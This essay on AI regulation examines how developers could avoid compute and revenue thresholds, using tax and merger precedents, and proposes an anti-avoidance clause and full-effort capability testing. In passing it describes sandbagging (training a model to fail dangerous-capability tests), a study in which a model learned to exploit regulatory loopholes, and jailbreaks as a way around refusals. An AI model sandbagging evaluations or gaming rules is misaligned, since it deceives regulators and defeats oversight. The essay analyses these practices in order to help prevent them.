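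In 2008, Pakistan let wage earners choose a second tax schedule, which in effect replaced each notch with kinks. The bunching at the old notches disappeared, and little or none appeared at the kinks.

*Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) studies a Spanish threshold that is a closer match for AI law because it triggers scrutiny rather than a higher tax. Companies with more than €6 million in revenue come under a special unit that has more auditors per taxpayer and more experienced auditors. In data on 285,570 companies from 1995 to 2007, many reported revenue just below the threshold. The average reduction in reported revenue was €94,000, or 1.6% of revenue. Among companies that responded to the threshold, it was between €276,000 and €520,000.

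Some of this bunching was probably misreporting. The pattern of spending on materials and wages at the threshold didn't fit companies that had merely produced less. It was also stronger in industries whose sales leave a paper trail, where extra auditors would have more to find.

In Japan, carmakers made some cars heavier to qualify for easier fuel-economy targets, which dropped in steps as weight increased. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) estimates that they added an average of 110 kg to 10% of vehicles. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which the rule was meant to save, and are more dangerous to other people on the road. The paper puts the loss at about $1 billion a year, by a rough calculation based mainly on the extra deaths.

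US merger law shows how companies can behave when a threshold exempts them from reporting. Companies must notify the antitrust authorities before a merger above a certain size. In 2001, Congress abruptly raised the threshold from $10–15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared newly exempt deals with bigger ones that still required notification. Among the newly exempt deals, investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply.

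It's less clear whether the extra mergers did any harm. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the higher threshold increased mergers but points out that the industry categories in the data are far broader than real markets, so two companies in one category may not compete at all. Companies may also have bought more small rivals simply because the paperwork had become cheaper.

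Other evidence makes it unlikely that paperwork or chance explains all the bunching. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart, summarises their study of US deals from 2001 to 2019. Deals bunched just below the notification threshold, and the bunching moved with the threshold each year. It didn't appear in hotels and real estate, where the notification rule never applies, or at the following year's threshold. Deals just below the threshold also included earnouts more often. These are payments that depend on later results, and they give the buyer more freedom in valuing the deal.

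### What the AI laws measure

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The US state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations and apply their heavier duties only to developers that also meet the $500 million revenue test.

Training compute is a useful trigger because it tends to rise with capability, a developer knows it early, and outsiders can check it. But like a car's weight in Japan's fuel-economy rules, it is not what the law is meant to control. A company that removes dangerous knowledge from a model to stay below a *capability* threshold has done what the rule was meant to achieve, while one that stays below a compute threshold by reaching the same capability with less compute has left the danger in place. So a regulator should prefer measures that a developer can't easily reduce without also making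 the model safer.

An enforcer can't rely on bunching statistics to find avoidance here, because at most a few dozen companies train models anywhere near these thresholds. The Spanish study had hundreds of thousands of companies. One training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations is suspicious, but it could be a coincidence. The checks in Kepler et al. are still useful on a small scale. If a developer's planned training runs shrink when a threshold falls, and only in places where the law applies, that is stronger evidence of avoidance than any single run.

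**What counts as training compute.** Developers use compute for many things besides the final training run, so how much they must declare depends on how training compute is defined. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the compute a developer uses to build a model, with a few exceptions. It criticises Frontier Model Forum guidelines for letting developers leave out discarded branches of a project and repeated computations.

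California's SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". The EU Act's recital 111 counts activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, and gives synthetic data generation as an example. The table applies the three approaches to an invented project, in units of 10^25 operations.

| Activity | Compute | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Casper and colleagues |
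|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 7.0 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data | 1.0 | Not mentioned | Counts | Counts |
| Training a larger "teacher" model | 4.0 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Abandoned training runs | 1.2 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counts |
| **Total that clearly counts** | | **8.5** | **9.5** | **14.7** |

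The project is far above the EU's own threshold by any method. But it is below the American threshold of 10 units under two definitions and well above it under the third.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the biggest difference in this example. It gives the new model much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of R1, the stronger model from which DeepSeek had distilled some of V3's abilities. New York's RAISE Act originally covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the state dropped that clause in March 2026.

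Dropping the clause doesn't exempt a company from the law if it has already trained a model above 10^26 operations. But the duties that apply to each frontier model may not cover a distilled model below the threshold, even if it's nearly as capable as the model it was distilled from.

Counting all the compute, including the teacher model's, has problems too. If one teacher helps train ten models, the rule has to specify whether each inherits all of the teacher's compute or a tenth of it. Counting the full amount for each is harder to game, because if the compute were divided, a developer could lower each model's share by releasing more models. But it would also make a small, weak model look like a frontier model if a large one contributed even a little data. Requiring a minimum contribution before the teacher's compute counts would help, but it would add another threshold that developers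 could stay just below.

Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as safety testing, so that the law doesn't discourage it. A developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that outsiders can audit. The proposal would also exempt open models and data that a developer gets free from others, since the developer often can't find out how much compute went into them. A company could exploit this by publishing a half-trained model and then downloading it as a "free" resource. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the project began. A developer could wait seven months, but in a fast-moving field the delay would set it back considerably.

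**Later modification** raises the question of who is responsible for the modified model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This creates another threshold that companies can stay just below, and it is fairly high, because a modest amount of further training can change a model's abilities a lot. SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024, had a separate threshold for further work on a model it already covered.

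Training thresholds also do not count the compute that customers use when they run the model. A developer can get better results by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times, without adding to the training total.

Revenue is harder to disguise than compute because accountants already check it and SB 53 combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. But a developer can still delay or avoid the law's heavier duties without manipulating anything. The law uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that passes $500 million in February 2027 doesn't face those duties until January 2028. A rich laboratory that sells nothing may never face them, however capable its models are.

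A company can stay below a threshold by splitting itself up. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez mention Spanish businesses that moved revenue into new legal entities, and Japanese ones that posed as several small firms to avoid registering for value-added tax. Rules that count affiliates together usually depend on ownership or control, so two independent companies that build a model together under contract might each stay below the threshold. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as one developer.

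### The perplexity proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure that is closer to capability than compute is. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of this number, called the "loss", which would be about 2.08. Lower values of either mean better predictions.

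Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He published OpenAI's figures as a start, even though competitors can learn from them where the company stands.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

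Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, so it doesn't include what reinforcement learning adds later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A perplexity limit loose enough to allow GPT-4o would also have allowed o3.

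Developers normally want their models to predict text well, but a perplexity limit gives them a reason to game the figure by making the *measured* predictions look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a deliberately silly example in which a very capable model never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor could spot this by looking at the loss for each piece of text, since a few absurd values would account for the infinite perplexity.

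Subtler cases would be harder to judge, because a developer might have good reasons for a change that also distorts the measurement, such as dividing text into different units or training a model to predict several words at once. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

Larsen and colleagues also point out that developers could obey the limit and keep discovering better training methods without using them. Capabilities could then jump when the limit rose or a company broke it. They would therefore prefer to restrict progress in training methods too. They still support a perplexity limit as it stands, if a reasonable third party administers it, because it would allow more time and others could amend it if they noticed blatant gaming.

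Kaplan's objections are strong if perplexity is the only limit but much weaker if it is one of several, and Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements.

### Remedies and their costs

**Graded duties** replace a notch with a gradual increase. Suppose the $5 million duty in the earlier example began at zero and rose by 10 cents for each dollar of revenue above $500 million, reaching the full amount at $550 million. A company would still keep 10 cents of profit from each extra dollar, so there would be no dominated range. Pakistan's 2008 reform suggests that most of the bunching would also disappear.

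Some duties can grow in this way, such as the number of hours of testing or the depth of an audit. Others can't, such as reporting a serious incident, which a company either does or doesn't do. Steps are a compromise, although carmakers bunched at the steps in Japan's fuel rules. Dividing the $5 million into five steps of $1 million leaves five notches, but a company can then gain at most $1 million by staying below any one of them. That may be less than it costs to rearrange a training run. Steps also make the law more complicated and add boundaries to argue about.

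Alternative triggers work only if exceeding any one of them is enough to impose the duties. The state laws impose their heavier duties only on developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so a developer can escape those duties by staying under either one. If exceeding either threshold were enough, it would have to stay under both. Casper and colleagues recommend separate triggers for compute and cost because developers can trade one for the other. For example, a developer could get below the compute threshold by replacing machine-generated data, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute, with data written by people, which is expensive but takes none. It may then exceed the cost threshold.

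More triggers also catch more harmless projects. If each of three independent triggers wrongly catches 5% of harmless models, together they catch about 14%.

**A safety buffer** puts the legal threshold below the level that worries the regulator. If danger starts at 10^26 operations and developers can plausibly hide half of their compute, the threshold should be 5 × 10^25. Developers may still bunch just below it, but at a safer level. The drawback is that developers that count honestly and have models between the two figures take on duties they didn't strictly need. Test scores can have buffers too, with the margin depending on how far weak testing might understate a model's capability.

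**Regulating the company** instead of the model removes much of the benefit of designing one model to fall just below a threshold. A law could apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing, and cover all its advanced models, including distilled ones and those it uses only internally. To escape the law, a company would have to shrink its whole research budget, a much bigger sacrifice than trimming one training run. The law has drawbacks, since it would cover harmless projects at big companies but not a small company with one very dangerous model. Splitting the company would become the best remaining way to avoid the law, so it would need strong rules on affiliates and partners. The state laws already take part of this approach by using a revenue test.

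**Thresholds need updating** because fixed ones go out of date. Spain never adjusted its €6 million threshold, and the number of companies in the special unit tripled between 1995 and 2007, mainly because of ordinary economic growth, while the unit's staffing stagnated. A compute threshold meant to catch a given capability has to fall as better training methods let developers reach that capability with less compute. A threshold meant to catch only the leading developers has to rise as computing budgets grow. Regulators need to decide which purpose a threshold serves before they adjust it.

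Casper and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold figures as often as every three or six months. Updating a threshold keeps it relevant, but the merger evidence shows that companies soon bunch just below the new one. Frequent changes also make it harder to plan a training run that takes months.

The EU combines **presumption and designation**. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the developer has to make the case that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its benchmark results, training data and number of users. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 operations therefore avoids the presumption, but its model can still be designated. The drawbacks are uncertainty for honest companies and a good deal of discretion for officials, who may use it unevenly or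 not at all.

American merger law suggests that such a power achieves little without information. The notification threshold determines only which mergers companies must report, and the authorities have always been free to challenge smaller ones. But investigations of the newly exempt deals collapsed because the authorities no longer heard about them. Companies also learned to disclose less about their deals. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023) reports that deals with undisclosed prices rose by nearly 50% relative to other deals in the decade after the change. When the Federal Trade Commission ordered the five largest technology companies to list a decade of acquisitions, it learned of more than 1,000 that they hadn't previously reported.

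The EU could reduce this problem by asking for a one-page notice of any model above, say, 3 × 10^24 operations. That would be another notch, but developers would have little reason to stay below it, because the form would take only an afternoon to fill in. Enforcing an anti-avoidance rule requires the same kind of information, since an enforcer can't disregard an arrangement it doesn't know about.

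## Writing a rule against avoidance

Even a carefully placed threshold can't cover arrangements that nobody foresaw. Legislators can close such gaps one at a time or add an anti-avoidance rule, which lets an enforcer disregard arrangements that obey a law's wording but defeat its purpose. Most experience with such rules comes from tax law, where courts have applied them for about ninety years.

### Why specific rules leave gaps

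A specific rule uses a measurable proxy that usually accompanies what the legislature is worried about. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that a compute threshold relies on two proxies, because compute stands in for capability and capability stands in for risk. Developers can exploit the gap between a proxy and what it stands for, and adding detail doesn't solve the problem, since every new definition or exemption creates another boundary. A 2010 US House of Representatives report, quoted in the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), came to the same conclusion about tax, finding that rules alone can't efficiently determine the right outcome for every transaction someone might devise.

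AI may make gaps in rules easier to find. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a fairly small open model by reinforcement learning in 72 simulated settings. For 32 of these, they took real regulations with known loopholes and removed the later amendments that closed those loopholes. They rewarded the model for good outcomes under the rules and never asked it to look for loopholes. It rediscovered 61.25% of the known ones.

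Sampling the same model many times without further training found 53.75%, so the model had much of the ability from the start. Its original training data may also have described some of these loopholes, which would make the result less impressive. Each time the model exploited a loophole, the system patched the rules, and the model moved on to subtler loopholes. Liu and colleagues found that this process did not stabilize, which is the more useful finding for legislators.

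### Where developers could avoid the EU AI Act

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) searched the EU AI Act for gaps the way a security tester searches software for flaws. They included only conduct that follows the Act's wording but goes against its intent and saves the company money. They call this "avoision" because it lies between avoidance and evasion, and they sort it into three tiers by which part of the Act the company tries to escape.

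| Target | Examples | Remedies they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The Act's scope | A person outside the EU reads a model's output and passes on a decision, so the company argues that nobody used the output in the EU | State that such arrangements are within scope |
| An exemption | A company labels commercial work as scientific research | Add conditions that tie the exemption to its purpose |
| A heavier category | A developer distills a small model from a large one, spreads training over many devices so that the compute is hard to count, or chooses tests that make the model look harmless | Technical standards for counting compute and choosing tests, and independent risk assessments |

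These are mostly predictions, since Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of a law that was still new. The predictions are based on precedents from other fields, such as Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under a research exemption. The more heavily regulated categories matter most for frontier developers. For example, the exemption for open-source models doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

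Sandbagging is also on their list, but it is hard to classify as lawful. A developer that trains a model to fail a test and reports the score as the model's real ability has probably given the regulator misleading information, and the Act allows fines for that.

The suggested remedies would close gaps that somebody has already thought of. In tax law, courts and legislatures have developed doctrines to address the gaps that nobody foresaw.

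### Substance over form

The best-known American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in a second company, and she wanted to sell those shares for herself. If her company had handed them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she created a new company, Averill, on 18 September 1928. Three days later, according to LexPlug's *Gregory v. Helvering*, her old company transferred the shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its stock to her. Within days she dissolved Averill, received the shares and sold them.

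The tax code treated corporate "reorganizations" favourably, and the Court accepted that her plan matched the definition. It still ruled against her because Averill had done no business and was never going to do any, so the plan was not the kind of reorganization Congress meant.

The Court also confirmed that people may lawfully arrange their affairs to pay less tax. Gregory lost because what she did was not "the thing which the statute intended", not because she wanted to save tax. By the same reasoning, a developer may choose the option with fewer duties if that option is real and lawmakers meant to leave it open.

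### The step transaction doctrine

Courts can also treat formally separate steps as one. The Tax Adviser's *A walk through the step-transaction doctrine* (2021) describes three tests for doing so, any of which a court may use. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and passes it to an affiliate, which trains it with another 6 × 10^25. Each run is below the American compute threshold of 10^26, but together they exceed it.

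| Test | What a court considers | Applied to the two training runs |
|---|---|---|
| End result | Whether the steps were parts of one plan from the outset | Did the companies intend from the start to produce a single model? |
| Interdependence | Whether the earlier steps would have been fruitless without the later ones | Would anyone have wanted the half-trained model? |
| Binding commitment | Whether the parties were bound to the later steps when they took the first | Did a contract oblige the affiliate to continue the training? |

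The tests can give different results. A half-trained model may have some value by itself, which weakens the case under the interdependence test. Courts seldom apply the binding-commitment test, and companies could easily avoid it by not signing anything.

The doctrine has limits that would also matter for AI. In *Esmark*, the Tax Court held that an overall plan is not enough to apply the doctrine if each step has lasting economic consequences. Courts generally let the tax authority combine steps that a taxpayer took, but not invent new ones. An AI regulator with the same powers could add the two training runs together, but not include a third run that never happened.

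### The economic substance test

In 2010, Congress wrote another judge-made doctrine into section 7701(o) of the tax code. The section, as GovInfo publishes it, applies to transactions to which the doctrine is "relevant". Such a transaction has economic substance only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effect on federal income tax.
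2. The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, again apart from federal income tax.

The expected profit before tax counts only if it is substantial compared with the expected tax benefit, so a $50,000 profit doesn't count in a scheme that saves $10 million in tax. A "transaction" includes a series of transactions.

*Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026) explains that the penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't adequately disclose the transaction. On $10 million of unpaid tax, adequate disclosure reduces the penalty from $4 million to $2 million. Good faith is generally no defence. The Tax Court upheld the 40% penalty in *Patel v. Commissioner* in November 2025, against taxpayers who had paid supposed insurance companies.

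The *Liberty Global* case shows how the test works on a sophisticated scheme. In December 2018, the telecoms company took four days to carry out a plan called Project Soy. The first three steps used dealings between related companies to create $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. In the fourth, the company sold a Belgian subsidiary to its British parent. The paper earnings let it treat its $2.4 billion gain on the sale as a dividend and claim a deduction for the full amount. It first paid tax on most of the gain, then sued for a refund of almost $110 million.

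Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps didn't meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial non-tax purpose. It argued that it had followed the tax code mechanically and that some steps were exempt because they were ordinary business transactions. In April 2026, the Tenth Circuit rejected this by two votes to one. It judged the project as a whole and found that without the first three steps, nothing supported the deduction. The court observed that if a few ordinary steps could protect a scheme, tax advisers would quickly learn to include some.

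The Treasury had also tried to close this gap with a regulation, but the trial court struck it down because the department had issued it without the required public consultation. The general doctrine still prevented the refund.

### The British and European rules

The UK's general anti-abuse rule, in force since 2013, applies to arrangements if it is reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was a main purpose. The arrangement must also be abusive, meaning it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Under this "double reasonableness" test, the tax authority, HMRC, loses if a court finds the scheme unreasonable but accepts that a sensible person could disagree. The court considers whether the results fit the policy behind the tax law, whether the steps were contrived and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law.

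HMRC bears the burden of proof. Before it acts, it generally has to refer the arrangement to an independent advisory panel, where three members give an opinion. The court must take the opinion into account but doesn't have to follow it. If HMRC wins, it makes a "just and reasonable" adjustment to the tax, and the taxpayer can also owe a penalty of 60% of the tax advantage.

This test protects honest disagreement well, but it also lets some doubtful arrangements through. The narrow reading OpenAI gave its framework in February 2026 would probably pass a similar test, since the text gives it some support.

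The EU's general rule against corporate tax avoidance is stricter. Under Article 6 of the Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive of 2016, member states must ignore an arrangement if a main purpose was to obtain a tax advantage that defeats the object or purpose of the law, and if the arrangement is not genuine. It is not genuine to the extent that it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality. The directive does not require a panel or a double reasonableness test, and it leaves penalties to the member states.

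American law treats mixed motives differently from the British and European rules. A company that distills a model partly to cut costs and partly to avoid a threshold meets the purpose condition of the American test because it has a substantial purpose apart from avoidance. Under the British and European rules, avoidance could still count as "one of the main purposes", and the outcome would depend on the rest of the test.

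### Two narrower rules

US merger law has a one-sentence anti-avoidance rule. Under rule 801.90, the authorities disregard any transaction or device that companies use for the purpose of avoiding the duty to notify a merger, and apply the law to the substance of the deal. The companies then have to notify. The enforcer has to show that the companies used the device to avoid notifying, but not that the merger harms competition.

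The American ban on structuring, which means splitting up cash deposits to avoid a bank report, covers one specific form of avoidance. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Someone who deposits $9,500 on each of three days to prevent a report commits a crime, even if the money came from a legal source and each deposit would otherwise be lawful.

Proving intent has been a problem here too. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, though prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant meant to evade the report. The ban was also easy to overuse. The tax authority seized the accounts of small businesses with legal earnings, and in 2019 Congress restricted such seizures mainly to money from illegal sources.

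A similar rule for AI could forbid developers from splitting a training run across companies or stages to stay below a compute threshold. It would be clearer than a general rule but would not cover other methods of avoidance.

### A model clause for AI thresholds

The following clause combines parts of these rules. It is an illustration and not the text of any law or bill.

> 1. This clause applies if a developer enters into an arrangement and
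>    - (a) it is reasonable to conclude from all the circumstances that a main purpose was to avoid the duties attached to a capability or compute threshold; and
>    - (b) the result is contrary to the threshold's aim, because a model escapes those duties even though it has, or could readily regain, the dangerous capabilities they are meant to control.
> 2. An arrangement includes a series of steps, a step taken by an affiliate or partner, a choice of tests, and a decision to stop or omit something.
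> 3. The regulator must treat the threshold as crossed from the date the developer would have crossed it without the arrangement.
> 4. This clause does not apply to the extent that an arrangement durably reduces the dangerous capability the threshold concerns.

The purpose test follows the British and European rules, and the requirement about the threshold's aim follows *Gregory*. The provision that counts a series of steps as one arrangement comes from section 7701(o). The remedy resembles rule 801.90. The developer takes on the duties it tried to avoid but isn't fined. A legislature could reserve fines for arrangements that also fail the double reasonableness test.

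A clause like this works only if the purpose of each threshold is written down. A regulator will struggle to show that an arrangement defeats a threshold's purpose if the threshold uses a phrase as vague as "meaningful uplift". The legislature should therefore state the purpose of each legal threshold and require developers to do the same for the thresholds they set themselves.

### Five test cases

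Suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations but, on its lawyers' advice, stops at 9.9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. Avoidance was plainly a main purpose, so the clause applies if stopping early also defeats the law's aim. It does if the model performs about as well on tests of dangerous capabilities as models trained just above the threshold. If the model is much weaker on those tests, the developer gave up significant capability to stay below the threshold, and the clause doesn't apply.

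This is the most debatable of the five cases. Another developer might stop at the same point because it ran out of money, and would have an equally dangerous model with no extra duties. The first developer could also object, as in *Esmark*, that the regulator is holding it responsible for training it never did. A legislature that agreed could remove the words "to stop" from the clause and rely on a power to designate models below the threshold, like the European Commission's, which doesn't depend on the developer's purpose. The case is much easier if the developer saves the model and resumes training months later under another name, because the regulator then only has to combine steps the developer took.

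**Distilling a large model into a small one.** Small models are cheaper to run, which is usually reason enough to make them. In that case avoiding the threshold is not a main purpose, so the clause doesn't apply, however dangerous the small model is. The clause might apply if the distilled model was barely cheaper to run and the company had recorded the threshold as its reason for making it.

A rule based on purpose therefore deals poorly with distillation from a model above a compute threshold, and a specific rule would do better. A May 2024 version of California's failed bill SB 1047, for example, also covered models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Legislators later removed this provision, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. A capability threshold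 avoids the problem, because a distilled model with the dangerous ability crosses it no matter how the developer trained it.

**Splitting work between affiliates.** The clause applies to the two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations if the companies divided the work to stay below the threshold. The regulator doesn't have to show that the half-trained model was worthless or that a contract required the second run. If an unrelated customer decides a year later to train the model further for its own reasons, there was no common plan and the clause doesn't apply. For affiliates, a rule that adds their compute together would be simpler, since nobody would have to prove why they split the work.

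**Testing a weaker version than the one deployed.** A developer might test a model with few tools and little time to reason, then sell it with more of both. This clearly breaches a law that requires tests of the version customers get. If the law only requires tests of "the model", the clause still prohibits the practice, because it covers the choice of tests. Volkswagen did something similar when it fitted cars with defeat devices that lowered their emissions during testing. The clause doesn't apply when a team improves a model after the tests without realising how much difference the change makes, but a duty to retest after significant changes could.

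**Removing hazardous training data.** Suppose a developer removes certain virology papers from its training data and openly says it did so only to stay below the biological threshold. Its intent to avoid the threshold is as clear as in the case of the shortened run. But if the model can no longer give the help that the threshold is meant to control, the law has achieved its purpose. The developer should keep the benefit of being below the threshold, just as a homeowner who insulates a roof only to get a tax credit should keep the credit. If a regulator treated the threshold as crossed, it would remove a good reason to make the model safer.

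Some existing rules would give the wrong result in this case if a legislature copied them word for word. A version of rule 801.90 would apply because it depends on purpose, not on whether the result is harmful. The developer would also fail the economic substance test, which requires a substantial purpose besides the legal benefit. Tax courts avoid this mistake by treating the test as irrelevant where Congress meant to reward the conduct.

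The reduction in risk has to be real and lasting. Testers should check whether the ability comes back after a modest amount of further training, or when the model has a search tool that can find the papers missing from its training data. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions wouldn't qualify if the knowledge is still there and easy to bring out. Removing only the facts that appear in the threshold test wouldn't qualify either.

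### Objections and safeguards

A developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run needs to know which duties will follow, and general rules make that harder to predict. Sixteen years after Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into law, courts still disagree about when it applies. In *Patel*, the Tax Court treated the doctrine's relevance as a separate question from its two conditions. In *Liberty Global*, the Tenth Circuit applied the doctrine to attempts to obtain a benefit that Congress didn't intend. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) complained that the *Liberty Global* decision gives no meaningful guidance and is in tension with *Patel*. The Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case on 17 August, with three judges dissenting (*Liberty Global v. United States*, 2026).

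**Advance clearance** would give developers more certainty. A developer would describe its plan before the training run, and the regulator would decide within a fixed time, say 30 days, whether the clause applied. The decision would bind the regulator as long as the description was complete and accurate. The regulator would need technical staff and strong security, because training plans are valuable secrets. It would also learn about arrangements it might otherwise never have discovered.

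**Safe harbours** are lists of conduct that the regulator promises not to challenge, such as removing hazardous data in a way that an outside tester has checked. They take less work than individual clearance but are easier to exploit. Liberty Global's argument about ordinary business steps was in effect a claim to a safe harbour. A safe harbour should therefore protect an arrangement only if all of it qualifies, not just one step.

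Critics worry as much about official discretion as about uncertainty. Judge Allison Eid, who dissented in *Liberty Global*, wrote that the majority had handed the government "a blank check" to attack transactions it dislikes. In Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026), business advocates and tax observers said the ruling would give the IRS more leeway. Enforcement can change a good deal without a new law. According to Preng and colleagues, the IRS used the doctrine sparingly for years after 2010, then began applying it aggressively in 2022.

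An expert panel like Britain's would restrain an AI regulator, particularly if the regulator had to publish its reasons for departing from the panel's advice. Finding members would be hard, since many people who understand frontier training work for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. The regulator should also bear the burden of proof, and developers should be able to appeal to a court.

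The clause could discourage useful research. Work on training efficiency lowers the compute needed for a given capability, so it can look like an attempt to stay below a compute threshold. Engineers might avoid such work, or stop writing down their reasons for it. The clause limits this risk because it applies only when the result is contrary to the threshold's aim, and it imposes only the safeguards the developer would otherwise have had to adopt. An outright exemption for research would go too far, because companies could relabel commercial projects as research.

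Purpose is hard to prove. Liberty Global's advisers left documents describing the mismatch they planned to exploit, and the company admitted the key facts, but future companies will be more careful. An objective test helps because the regulator can prove its case without an admission. It can compare the original training plan with the final one, ask what the change cost, and look for any benefit other than avoiding the threshold. A developer that spent an extra $20 million to divide a run between two companies, and gained nothing else, would have trouble explaining why. Stopping a run early is harder to judge because it also saves money.

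### Whether general rules change behaviour

There is little good evidence on how well general anti-avoidance rules work. Governments often adopt them alongside other reforms, which makes their effects hard to separate, and nobody counts the schemes that companies abandon on legal advice.

The merger evidence is discouraging. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found that deals bunched just below the notification threshold between 2001 and 2019, and Rule 801.90 was in force throughout. The rule may have reduced the bunching, but it clearly didn't end it. One likely reason is that a slightly lower price or a payment tied to later results can have a normal commercial explanation, so the authorities would struggle to prove that it was meant to avoid notification. An AI regulator would have the same trouble with early stopping and distillation.

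Liberty Global went ahead with Project Soy eight years after Congress wrote the economic substance test and its penalties into law. The plan went through sixteen versions, and executives knew that the Treasury might close the gap retroactively. But the IRS rarely used the doctrine at the time, so the company may have feared the rule less than its wording would suggest. We also can't tell from a single court case whether the rule deterred other companies.

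The evidence is clearer that such rules change how companies prepare and document their plans. The Tax Adviser recommends giving each step its own business purpose, avoiding binding commitments at the start, and not dealing only with related parties. It also warns that steps close together in time are more likely to look like one transaction. Some of this advice leads to transactions with more substance, which is the doctrine's purpose, but a company can also use the advice to make a scheme look better. An AI regulator should expect developers' lawyers to produce similar advice soon after any anti-avoidance clause becomes law.

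## Requiring full-effort capability tests

An anti-avoidance clause can cover a developer's choice of weak tests, but the regulator has to show that avoidance was a main purpose. A testing standard instead specifies how hard a developer must try to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and a developer that tries less hard breaches it whatever its reasons.

### What raises a model's score

The same model can get very different scores depending on how testers run it. Suppose a model scores 70% on a test with the standard software and 90% with software adapted to that model. If the threshold were 80%, the choice of software alone would decide whether the model had crossed it.

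Elicitation can improve a model's performance about as much as training it with five to twenty times more compute, according to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute. At that rate, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could, with good elicitation, match one trained with 10^26 or more and run without it. The American state laws set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations.

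The main methods differ in how easily someone outside the company could use them.

| Method | What the tester does | Who else could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Gives clearer instructions or worked examples, or tells the model to plan its steps | Any user |
| Repeated attempts | Runs a task several times and keeps the best answer | Any user who can recognise a good answer |
| Tools and scaffolding | Connects the model to a command line, a browser or other copies of itself | Anyone who can write or download the software |
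| Larger run-time budget | Lets the model reason or work for longer | Anyone who can pay for it |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model a little more on similar tasks | Anyone with the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or customers if the developer sells fine-tuning |
| Version without refusals | Tests a variant that lacks the usual safety training | Anyone with the weights; other users can get part of the way with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round refusals |

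Repeated attempts matter most on tasks that a model solves only occasionally. If it succeeds one time in ten, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9^10). Counting the best of ten attempts is fair in cybersecurity, because an attacker can see whether an exploit works. It would overstate the danger for laboratory protocols, because a novice with ten conflicting protocols may not know which is right.

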